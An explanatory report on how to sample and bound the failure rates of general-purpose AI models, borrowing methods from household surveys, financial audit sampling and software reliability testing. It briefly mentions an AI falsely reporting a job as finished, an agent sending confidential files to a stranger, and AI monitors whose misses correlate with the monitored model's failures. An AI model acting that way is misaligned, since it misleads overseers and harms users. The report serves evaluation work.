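# Sampling designs for estimating the failure rates of general-purpose AI models

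## What a failure rate describes, and why there is no list of tasks to sample from

A general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any request in ordinary language and responds with text, code or actions on a computer. Developers, customers and regulators want to know how often such a model fails, for example by giving wrong medical advice or reporting that it finished a job when it did not. Nobody can check every reply, so an auditor runs the model on a sample of cases, counts the failures and reports a rate. The methods come mostly from household surveys, financial auditing and software testing. They work best when the auditor can say which cases the rate describes and draw from those cases at random, both of which are hard to do for a general-purpose model.

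### The rate as a weighted average

A failure rate is the share of cases in a stated population in which the model's output counts as a failure under a stated rule. In symbols,

p = Σ w(x) · f(x)

where x runs over the cases in the population, w(x) is the share of the population that case x makes up (the shares sum to 1), and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on x. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives this formula for components that always return the same response to the same input, so that f(x) is either 0 or 1. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and for them f(x) can lie anywhere in between.

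A failure rate depends as much on the weight given to each kind of request as on the model itself. For example, a hypothetical model that answers three kinds of request could have different failure rates at two workplaces that make those requests in different proportions.

| Kind of request | Chance of failure | Share of requests, office | Share of requests, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | 1% | 90% | 30% |
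| Write code | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Check a medicine dose | 20% | 1% | 60% |
| **Failure rate** | | **1.55%** | **12.8%** |

The same model on the same day fails about once in 65 requests at the office and about once in eight at the clinic. Software reliability engineers call the column of shares an operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over the inputs that a system meets in actual use. The failure rates of real models also vary with their inputs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites results from that earlier paper in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user would see a failure rate of 12.7% if nine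 in ten of their questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and 41.2% with the opposite mix.

### What survey statisticians have that auditors lack

A sampler needs a target population, which is the full set of cases that the results should describe, and a sampling frame, which is the list or procedure from which the sampler actually draws cases. The American Community Survey, a household survey that the US Census Bureau runs continuously, has both. It sampled about 3.54 million housing units a year when Williams (2013) described it in *The American Community Survey*. Its target population includes every housing unit in the country. Its sampling frame comes from a file of addresses, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sample Design and Selection* describes as the official inventory of known living quarters.

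With a frame in hand, the sampler can give every address an inclusion probability, a known chance of entering the sample. If each chance is known and above zero, the result is a probability sample. The chances need not be equal. Suppose the sampler draws one address in 10 in a small county and one in 100 in a large one. Each sampled address in the small county then stands for 10 addresses and each one in the large county for 100. These factors are the weights, one divided by the inclusion probability, and with them the estimate of a rate over N cases becomes

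p̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled cases, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the inclusion probability of case i. Over repeated draws this estimate averages out to the true rate in the frame.

The Bureau's file covers only dwellings that the Bureau knows about, so any others have no chance of selection. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook of Surveys on Individuals and Households* (2025) calls such gaps undercoverage and gives the example of people without phones in a phone survey. In an earlier chapter on household surveys, the Division warned that readers may assume the results include people living in institutions, even when the sampling never reached them.

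Undercoverage causes bias, an error that shifts estimates in the same direction in every sample. Sampling error comes from which cases happen to be drawn, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the cases in an auditor's frame, but the frame omits a tenth of the target population, and the model fails on 12% of the omitted cases. The true failure rate for the whole population is 3%. A random sample of 2,000 cases from the frame will typically give a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%, and a sample of 200,000 an interval of about 1.94% to 2.06%. Both intervals miss the true rate, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around 2%.

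An uneven draw from a complete frame causes similar errors when the analysis treats it as uniform. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users had graded every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and computed averages as if the draw had been uniform. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. When the sample held 5% of the responses, the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome was only about 0.03, small enough that an auditor might not worry about it.

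### Why a general-purpose model has no frame

Unlike a country's addresses, which are finite in number and mostly stay the same, the possible inputs to a language model can't all be listed in advance. An input is free text of almost any length, and it often includes everything earlier in the conversation, attached documents, search results and the state of whatever files or accounts the model is working on.

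Listing tasks, such as "summarise a contract" or "fix a bug", instead of inputs reduces the problem but does not remove it. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. Newer models may vary less, but for any model that responds to wording, the auditor needs to know how often users phrase each task in each way, as well as how often each task occurs.

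Benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, may be good task lists for some narrow tasks, but there is little reason to treat them as lists of everything a model can do. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the collections then used as general tests resembled convenience samples, built from whatever their makers had to hand. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, and another 27.0% used convenience sampling along with other methods. Even random sampling covers only the task space that the makers defined, which in one of the review's examples was informal text from a database of academic papers.

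The population also changes over time. People find new uses for a model after its release, and its developer changes the instructions, search tools and filters around it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its users' behaviour changes. This is a bigger problem for an outside auditor with an old log, who, unlike OpenAI, cannot see current traffic.

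#### Message, conversation, task or user

Even a complete, fixed record of use would not determine what counts as one case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. These figures describe what users wrote, not model failures, but failure rates depend on the unit in the same way. If a model failed on one reply in 1,000, independently each time, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of containing at least one failure.

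That sum assumes independence, which is doubtful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation goes on. A failure rate measured on opening messages would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in hour-long conversations, and it can't be converted into that rate without data on long conversations. Outcomes within a conversation also tend to be correlated, so 2,000 replies from 40 conversations can hold much less information than 2,000 replies from 2,000 separate conversations.

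Particular services can have a sensible unit. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating models, uses one complete input to the whole workflow, which in its case study is one chemical substance to assess. Zhao's example is a billing dispute, which starts with a new request from the customer and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to staff, abandonment or a turn limit. A general-purpose assistant handles billing disputes, bedtime stories and week-long programming jobs, and it's hard to see one unit that suits all of them.

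#### Which weights

Frequency is the natural weight for predicting how many failures will occur, but other weights are defensible. A regulator may care more about harm. If a coding error counts as twice as serious as a bad email, and a wrong medicine dose as 50 times as serious, the office in the table above has a harm-weighted failure rate of 7.5%, compared with 1.55% when weighted by frequency. An auditor may want to weight every kind of request equally, perhaps because a frequency-weighted average would hide failures that affect people with rare uses. The rate is then 8.7%. These rates measure different things, so statistics cannot settle which one to report.

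Frequency weights also have to be estimated. Suppose the office has a log of only 200 requests, two of them about doses. *More Agents, More Reliable?* lets each weight vary over a range when logs are small. The standard formulas for its statistical model, with a prior weight of two cases, put the share of dose questions between 2/202 and 4/202, or roughly 1% to 2%. Dose questions alone then add between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points to the office's failure rate, before accounting for uncertainty about how often the AI model gets doses wrong.

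### Which input arrives, and which output the model draws

Two kinds of chance enter any measured rate. One is which inputs happen to land in the sample. The other is which output the model happens to produce on each, since a second run on the same input may go differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise and notes that their variances add up to the total. For n random inputs with k runs each, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of the estimated average as

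(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

where μ is the average chance of the outcome and σ² measures how much that chance differs from input to input.

A model that always fails on 5% of inputs and never on the rest has the same failure rate as a model that fails 5% of the time on every input. With 1,000 inputs and one run each, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points for both. Running each input ten times leaves the standard error at 0.69 for the first model, because its outcomes repeat, but reduces it to 0.22 for the second. The formula implies that an auditor with a fixed number of runs should usually use each run on a new input, unless new inputs are expensive to obtain. Repeated runs do help estimate f(x), the elicitation probability of a single input, which some methods use to forecast failures too rare to appear in a sample.

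The mixture also differs between real tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, splits the variance of benchmark results in this way. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, more of the variation came from differences between repeated attempts at the same question.

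Whether an error bar should include both kinds of chance depends on the claim. For accuracy on one fixed set of questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, it should include only the randomness of the model's outputs. For accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, it must also include the chance in which questions were selected for the test. An auditor who wants to say how often a model fails in use nearly always needs generalized accuracy.

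### Estimating a rate is different from hunting for failures

Much safety testing of AI models aims to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour with whatever inputs seem promising, and change tactics as they learn. This is valuable because one reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but the share of attempts that succeed depends heavily on who is attempting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, factors including the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome, and finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because changing the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat under study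 or the sampling protocol can alter the rate while the model stays the same.

OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and automated graders rated it as compliant with the company's standards 92% of the time. OpenAI had picked the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model fails users in distress.

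Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A team could find and fix many faults but barely change the failure rate. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. An auditor can use the same sample to search for failures and estimate their rate, but only if the auditor knows how much more often the search picked each case than real use would, and weights the results accordingly.

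### Where the validity of an estimate comes from

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 conversations with equal chance from a log of a million and has accurate graders check the sample. The resulting confidence interval for the failure rate applies to the whole log, whatever it contains, because the auditor controlled the draw. Statisticians call this design-based inference. Kawano and colleagues recommend it for AI evaluation partly because it doesn't assume that the cases come from a stable wider distribution, so the estimate still describes that log when users and systems change.

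Model-based inference relies on assumptions about how the data arose. The auditor might assume that the questions in a benchmark behave like random draws from all similar questions, or that their difficulty follows a bell curve. These assumptions often make the intervals narrower, as Keller and colleagues found with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and they allow estimates for small groups of cases to use information from larger groups. Only some of the assumptions can be checked. The most troublesome of those that cannot be checked concern how cases reached the graders. Conversations are often reviewed because a user complained or a filter flagged them, and Kawano and colleagues point out that the graded cases alone cannot confirm any model of that selection.

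When an auditor tests a general-purpose model on a random sample from a frame, such as a collection of benchmark tasks or a log of real conversations on which to run the model again, the results support conclusions about that frame. Extending those conclusions to the target population, which includes next month's users and the requests that nobody logged, still requires assuming that the missing cases resemble those in the frame.

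## How audit sampling bounds an error rate when few or no errors are found

Financial auditors often judge a whole year of transactions after checking a few dozen of them. Most of the items they check are correct, so they need to know how high the error rate could be in the rest. Their method also works for AI models if the auditor can draw cases at random from a list.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530. National bodies adopt it with small changes, as Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) did in *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Auditors of US listed companies follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *Audit Sampling* (2025), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is a working guide with tables and case studies. In August, the IAASB (2026)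 proposed revisions to three related standards, on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, but not to ISA 530.

### Attribute sampling, step by step

Attribute sampling estimates how often items in a population have a yes-or-no property. Auditors mostly use it to test controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each invoice before the company pays it. They call a payment without approval a deviation, which corresponds to a failure in a test of an AI model.

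1. Define what counts as a deviation. The FRC asks for a definition that covers every condition relevant to the purpose of the test, and no others.
2. Set the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate the auditor could accept. The PCAOB gives 5% or less as reasonable when the auditor will rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other evidence will support the conclusion.
3. Set the risk of wrong acceptance, which is the chance that a sample passes although the true rate is above the tolerable rate. The PCAOB mentions 5% to 10%.
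4. Choose the sample size. The auditor needs more items if the tolerable rate is lower, the accepted risk is lower or the expected deviation rate is higher.
5. Draw the items at random, so that each has a known chance of selection, and check every one. The auditor replaces an item that turns out to be irrelevant, such as a properly cancelled cheque. An item that the auditor cannot check, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, ordinarily counts as a deviation.
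6. Calculate an upper confidence bound for the deviation rate, and accept the control if the bound is no higher than the tolerable rate. Otherwise the auditor can extend the sample, test another control or check more of the accounts directly.

Auditors ordinarily count an item as an error if its paperwork is lost. This rule matters for AI tests because some runs time out and graders can't decide some cases. Suppose 3,000 runs include no clear failures but ten largely unreadable outputs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% if the evaluator drops those ten, and about 0.56% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

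The HKICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2009), the Hong Kong version of ISA 530, also allows auditors to dismiss a deviation as a fluke only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the problem does not affect the rest of the population. An AI evaluator who discards a failure because the prompt was odd should probably meet a similar standard, since users send odd prompts too.

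### What a sample with no failures shows

If a model fails on a share p of the cases in a list, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were above the bound, a sample of this size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time.

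If a sample of 60 items contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. This matches a PCAOB example in which an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% may accept a control after finding no deviations in 60 items. With 3,000 error-free cases, the bound is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who wants a bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 error-free cases.

Population size hardly affects these numbers unless the population is very small. A random sample of 3,000 conversations with no failures supports nearly the same bound whether the log holds a million conversations or a billion. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below the bound, which would require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before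 sampling.

Auditors call it discovery sampling when they plan a sample expecting to find no deviations. For a 5% tolerable rate and a 5% risk, the smallest such sample is 59 items. An audit guide from the US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2024), bases its sample sizes on an expectation of no exceptions. Auditors who follow it must report every exception they find, but they don't have to test more items as a result.

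Small discovery samples often reject systems that are good enough. A control with a true deviation rate of 1% is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of passing a 59-item test that allows no deviations. A 181-item test can allow up to four deviations at the same 5% risk of wrong acceptance, and the same control would pass it about 96% of the time. An AI developer who expects a few failures should therefore plan a larger test from the start.

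Auditors test far fewer items than this for some computer systems. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter in the 2017 edition of the AICPA guide, explains that IT systems process transactions consistently unless someone changes them, so testing each type of operation once may be enough if controls over changes are effective. This reasoning does not apply to language models, because their outputs vary between runs and with the wording of the input.

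### The exact bound when failures appear

With k failures in n cases, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson or exact binomial bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean sample. In a spreadsheet, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

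Auditors usually look up the upper limit on the deviation rate in a table. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from the AICPA guide, the upper limit for 60 items is 4.9% with no deviations, 7.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The PCAOB uses two or more deviations as its example of a failed test and leaves the case of one deviation to professional judgement. By the table's figures, one deviation puts the upper limit above a 5% tolerable rate. The limit is still 6.4% if the auditor accepts a 10% risk of overreliance.

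Many AI evaluations instead report the observed rate plus a multiple of its standard error. This method relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when failures are rare, as the bounds for a sample of 3,000 show.

| Failures in 3,000 cases | Observed rate | Exact 95% upper bound | Normal 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% | 0.088% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.258% | 0.195% |
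| 10 | 0.333% | 0.565% | 0.506% |

The normal approximation estimates uncertainty from the failures in the sample. If there are none, the estimated uncertainty is zero, and so is the upper bound on the failure rate. The method also assumes that estimates are equally likely to fall above or below the true rate, but counts of rare events are skewed. A model that fails on average once in 2,000 cases would produce no failures in about 22% of samples of 3,000, and the bound would be zero each time. A nominal 95% bound would therefore be correct only about 78% of the time.

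The exact bound, by contrast, is often somewhat higher than necessary, because failures come in whole numbers and its coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every failure rate. An auditor trying to avoid wrongly approving a system will usually prefer a bound that is too high to one that is too low.

### Sampling by value, and by severity

In attribute sampling, a wrong $20 invoice counts as much as a wrong $2 million one. Auditors who want to bound the amount of money in error use monetary-unit sampling, which treats every dollar in an account as a separate unit. They draw a sample of those dollars and examine the invoices that contain them.

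For example, an auditor could sample 100 dollars from a $1 million account by picking a random starting point and taking every 10,000th dollar. A $5,000 invoice would have a 50% chance of selection and a $50 invoice a 0.5% chance. The FRC notes that this method directs effort to the larger items and can allow smaller samples.

Some invoices are only partly wrong. If the company recorded $400 for an invoice that should have been $200, half the recorded amount is in error, and auditors give the invoice a taint of 0.5. The average taint in the sample, counting correct invoices as zero, estimates the share of the account's recorded value that is in error.

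Auditors often put an upper bound on that share with a formula named after Kenneth Stringer, an American auditor. It starts from the bound for a clean sample and adds part of the increase that each further error would cause:

bound = u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) · t₁ + (u₂ − u₁) · t₂ + …

Here uₖ is the exact binomial bound for k errors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints from largest to smallest. With 100 sampled dollars, u₀, u₁ and u₂ are 3.0%, 4.7% and 6.2%. If the auditor finds one taint of 0.5 and another of 0.1, the bound is 3.0 + 1.7 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.1, or 4.0% of the account, which is $40,000. The best estimate of the total error is $6,000. The Stringer bound tends to be too high in simulations, especially when most errors are small.

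An AI evaluator could try sampling by severity of harm instead of by money. Suppose a log contains a million requests, of which 10,000 ask about medicine doses and the rest ask for emails. If a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a bad email, the log contains 1,490,000 units of possible harm, about a third of them in dose requests. A sample of 3,000 drawn in proportion to severity would include about 1,000 dose requests, while an equal-chance sample would include about 30. If the evaluator found no errors in the severity-weighted sample, they could bound the total harm at about 1,490 units, equivalent to 30 wrong doses or 1,490 bad emails.

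To do this, the evaluator must assign every request in the log a severity before running the model, just as every invoice has a recorded value before the audit. It must make sense to add these severities together. If a wrong dose is scored as 50 times as severe as a bad email, then 50 bad emails must be as serious as one wrong dose. Each severity must also be the maximum harm that a failure on that request could cause. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value (assuming the true value isn't negative), but an email request that looks trivial could lead an AI agent to send confidential files to a stranger. The bound on total harm fails if such cases are common enough, and it's hard to see how an evaluator could rule them out in advance.

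### When 3,000 runs are worth far fewer

The binomial formulas assume independent draws, which replies to the same user usually are not. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of replies per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If an evaluator takes 50 replies from each of 60 users and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8 and the 3,000 replies are worth about 278 independent ones. If all of them were clean, the upper bound would be about 1.1%, eleven times higher than the calculation that ignores the users.

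Repeated runs on one prompt cause the same problem. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts 20 to 100 times each and treated every run as an independent trial. Broadwater warns that correlation between runs, for example from shared servers, would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Even without such correlation, running 90 prompts 100 times each samples only 90 of the prompts that users might send. If ρ between runs on the same prompt were 0.5, the 9,000 runs would give about as much information as 180 runs on separate prompts.

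An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a sample with no failures, because every outcome is the same. A cautious evaluator can take ρ to be 1 and count users or prompts instead of replies as the sample size. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 random prompts and runs each 150 times, for 3,000 runs in total. A model that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others would still complete all 3,000 runs without a failure about two-thirds of the time.

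The bound also applies only to the settings the model ran with, such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt 100 times at several temperatures. The pooled failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

### Stopping early without breaking the bound

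An auditor who extends a sample after finding a deviation gives the control a second chance to pass. With a 5% tolerable rate, a control passes with no deviations in 59 items or one in 93. If the auditor checks 59 items and extends to 93 only after finding exactly one deviation, a control with a true deviation rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of about 5% with either sample size alone. Further extensions would raise this risk more. Some audit plans avoid this by fixing the stages in advance and making each one stricter.

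A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each case, with at least a 95% chance that every one of these intervals contains the true rate, so the auditor can check the results continuously and stop at any time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) builds such sequences from a kind of betting game.

A simple version tests whether a failure rate could be 5% or more. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new case will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 5%. If the rate is 5% or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject a failure rate of 5% or more as soon as the gambler has $20, however many cases that takes.

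A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches $20 after 59 clean cases, the same number as in the fixed plan, but a single failure loses all the money. A gambler who stakes half each time needs 116 clean cases but can continue after a failure, and each failure adds about 27 more.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on 33,403 labels for wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The method needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence. The normal approximation needed 1,481, even when given the true variance, which an auditor would not know. Much of the reduction came from using predictions to direct checks towards uncertain groups of records. But a margin of 2 percentage points is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 0.1%, and an evaluator still needs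 thousands of cases to estimate rates that low with any of these methods.

### Rates too low to establish by testing

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many error-free cases. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for systems such as aircraft controls, which might need a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. A system with that failure probability would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too few to distinguish the system reliably from one that fails ten times as often. In their example, the testers wait for three failures, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

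Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception when a system receives only one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, which cuts the expected test time to 1.32 years. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI model in parallel, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. If a person needs five minutes per case, checking 300,000 cases takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Automated graders are much faster, but their mistakes can easily outnumber failures this rare.

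Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of claiming low failure rates without so much testing. One was to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated that finding just the last bug before reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend held perfectly.

The other approach was to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same problem can arise when one AI model monitors another. If the first model fails once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000 on average, the pair fails once in a million cases only if that average is taken over the first model's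 actual failures. A miss rate measured on easier examples could be far too low.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993. They argued that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work when discussing IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard recommends probabilistic testing but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

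#### Adding prior evidence

The usual reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also know how they built a system, how earlier versions performed and what other checks it has passed. In a simple Bayesian model, this knowledge is worth some number b of imaginary clean cases. After n real clean cases, the 95% bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + b))

This shows how much of a claim comes from the prior. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 after 3,000 clean tests, an evaluator needs prior evidence worth about 297,000 clean cases. The tests supply only about 1% of the support, so the evaluator's argument should mostly explain where the other 99% comes from.

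Financial auditors can explicitly use judgements about other safeguards to justify a smaller sample. The PCAOB describes a model in which the overall risk of missing a serious error is the product of four risks: that the error could arise, that the company's controls then miss it, that the auditor's other checks also miss it, and that the sample misses it too. If the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and sets the first three risks at 100%, 50% and 30%, the sample can have a risk of 33%. For a monetary-unit sample with no errors and a tolerable misstatement of 5% of the account, raising the sample's risk from 5% to 33% reduces the required size from 59 to 22. This reduction depends on the auditor's judgements of 50% and 30%, and the PCAOB does not intend the model as a complete formula.

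Prior evidence is more convincing for simple components. Suppose an AI agent wrongly attempts a payment above $100 in one task in 1,000, and a short piece of ordinary code blocks all payments above that amount. If engineers have good grounds to believe there is at most a 1% chance that the code contains any fault, and that chance is unrelated to which tasks the agent gets wrong, the probability of a wrong payment above $100 is at most 1 in 100,000 per task. Multiplying the two figures is safer here than with two AI models because the second figure is the chance that the code has any fault, and the calculation already assumes that faulty code would let every such payment through. A similar claim that a language model has no faults would be very hard to defend.

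### The ledger behind the sample

An auditor testing payments usually starts with a ledger in which each payment has a number, a date and an amount. The auditor can use the entries as the sampling frame and the amounts as the weights for monetary-unit sampling. The FRC expects auditors to gather evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

The PCAOB warns that sampling the items recorded in a ledger cannot reveal omitted ones, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales might start from shipping documents instead. But the auditor at least has a definite set of transactions for the year and other records to compare with the ledger.

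Someone evaluating a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of an auditor's ledger, which lists every item that could be sampled. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 cases drawn at random from a large benchmark, that result bounds its failure rate at about 0.1% for that benchmark only.

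## What auditors use in place of a task list

An auditor who has no list of everything users might ask can draw cases from a narrower source, such as a chat log, a catalogue of jobs or a benchmark. Each of these substitute frames covers a different population.

| Substitute frame | How the auditor draws a case | What the rate describes | What the auditor cannot draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Picks a stored request at random | One service over one period | Requests the service never received or did not keep |
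| Public chat collection | Picks a published conversation at random | People who agreed to share their chats | Most private and commercial use |
| List of jobs and work tasks | Picks a task, then writes or collects an example | The listed tasks, often weighted equally | Use outside work |
| Grid of topics, users and situations | Picks a combination and has a model write a case | The mixture the designer chose | Combinations the designer left out |
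| Template with variable parts | Fills the gaps at random | Every way of filling that template | Any other wording |
| Existing benchmark | Picks a question at random | That set of questions | Tasks that are hard to collect or score |
| Complaints and incident reports | Picks a report at random | Cases that somebody reported | Successes, and failures nobody reported |

### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced a simpler version of this problem in programs with a fixed set of functions. In 1993 John Musa, an American reliability engineer, published what became a standard solution. The tester lists the types of user and the functions each type uses, estimates how often each function occurs, and tests the functions in those proportions. If customers make 70% of the requests to a banking program and 40% of their requests are balance checks, 28% of the tests should be balance checks by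 customers.

Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a system that forwards phone calls to its subscribers. A voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager has a probability of 0.18, so about 180 of every 1,000 test runs should be such calls. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology also recommend running the tests in random order and writing a program to check each result. If the probabilities match actual use, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

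The method suits Fone Follower because its engineers could list its operations. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system at the end, such as processing a fax call. A language model has no such list of operations, so analysts group requests instead. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends grouping requests of about equal difficulty, using features such as the type of task and the evidence available. If a "coding" group mixes one-line fixes with week-long projects, its failure rate can double when users bring bigger projects, even if coding's share of requests stays the same.

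Auditors can group tasks more easily than they can find out how often each group comes up in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data for their reliability model, so they weighted each subject by the number of questions in its benchmark datasets. A subject with 2,000 questions counts ten times as much as one with 200, regardless of how often people ask about either. They present this weighting as a simulation and leave estimating real usage profiles to future work.

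### Usage logs and public chat collections

A usage log reflects how often users make each kind of request, so the auditor can sample stored requests with equal probability and needs no weights. Internet companies already monitor other kinds of traffic this way. Kawano and colleagues cite a system at Pinterest that uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks the site's rules.

Even a developer's own log has gaps. Some business customers don't let the developer keep their requests, and some users delete their conversations. The log also omits uses that people have not tried yet, perhaps because an earlier model was bad at them. Outside auditors can rarely see even this incomplete log.

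Anyone can sample from a public chat collection, but it includes only people who agreed to share their chats. WildChat, for example, contains conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing them. These people probably paste in fewer employment contracts and medical records than other users, so their chats are weak evidence of how often a model fails on such documents.

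The way researchers built a collection can also unintentionally change the weights. In PRISM, the collection of rated conversations that Kawano and colleagues used, each participant's opening message went to up to four models, while each later message got two responses from one model. An auditor who draws responses at random is therefore twice as likely to pick some opening messages as a given later one. The auditor can avoid this by drawing messages first, then one response to each.

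### Lists of jobs and work tasks

Lists of work tasks can cover uses that logs miss, including work that people do not yet give to AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to use such a list. Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into tasks, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save workers at least 10% of their time. They then collected up to two written examples of each task and dropped any example that people with experience of the job judged unrealistic. This left 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

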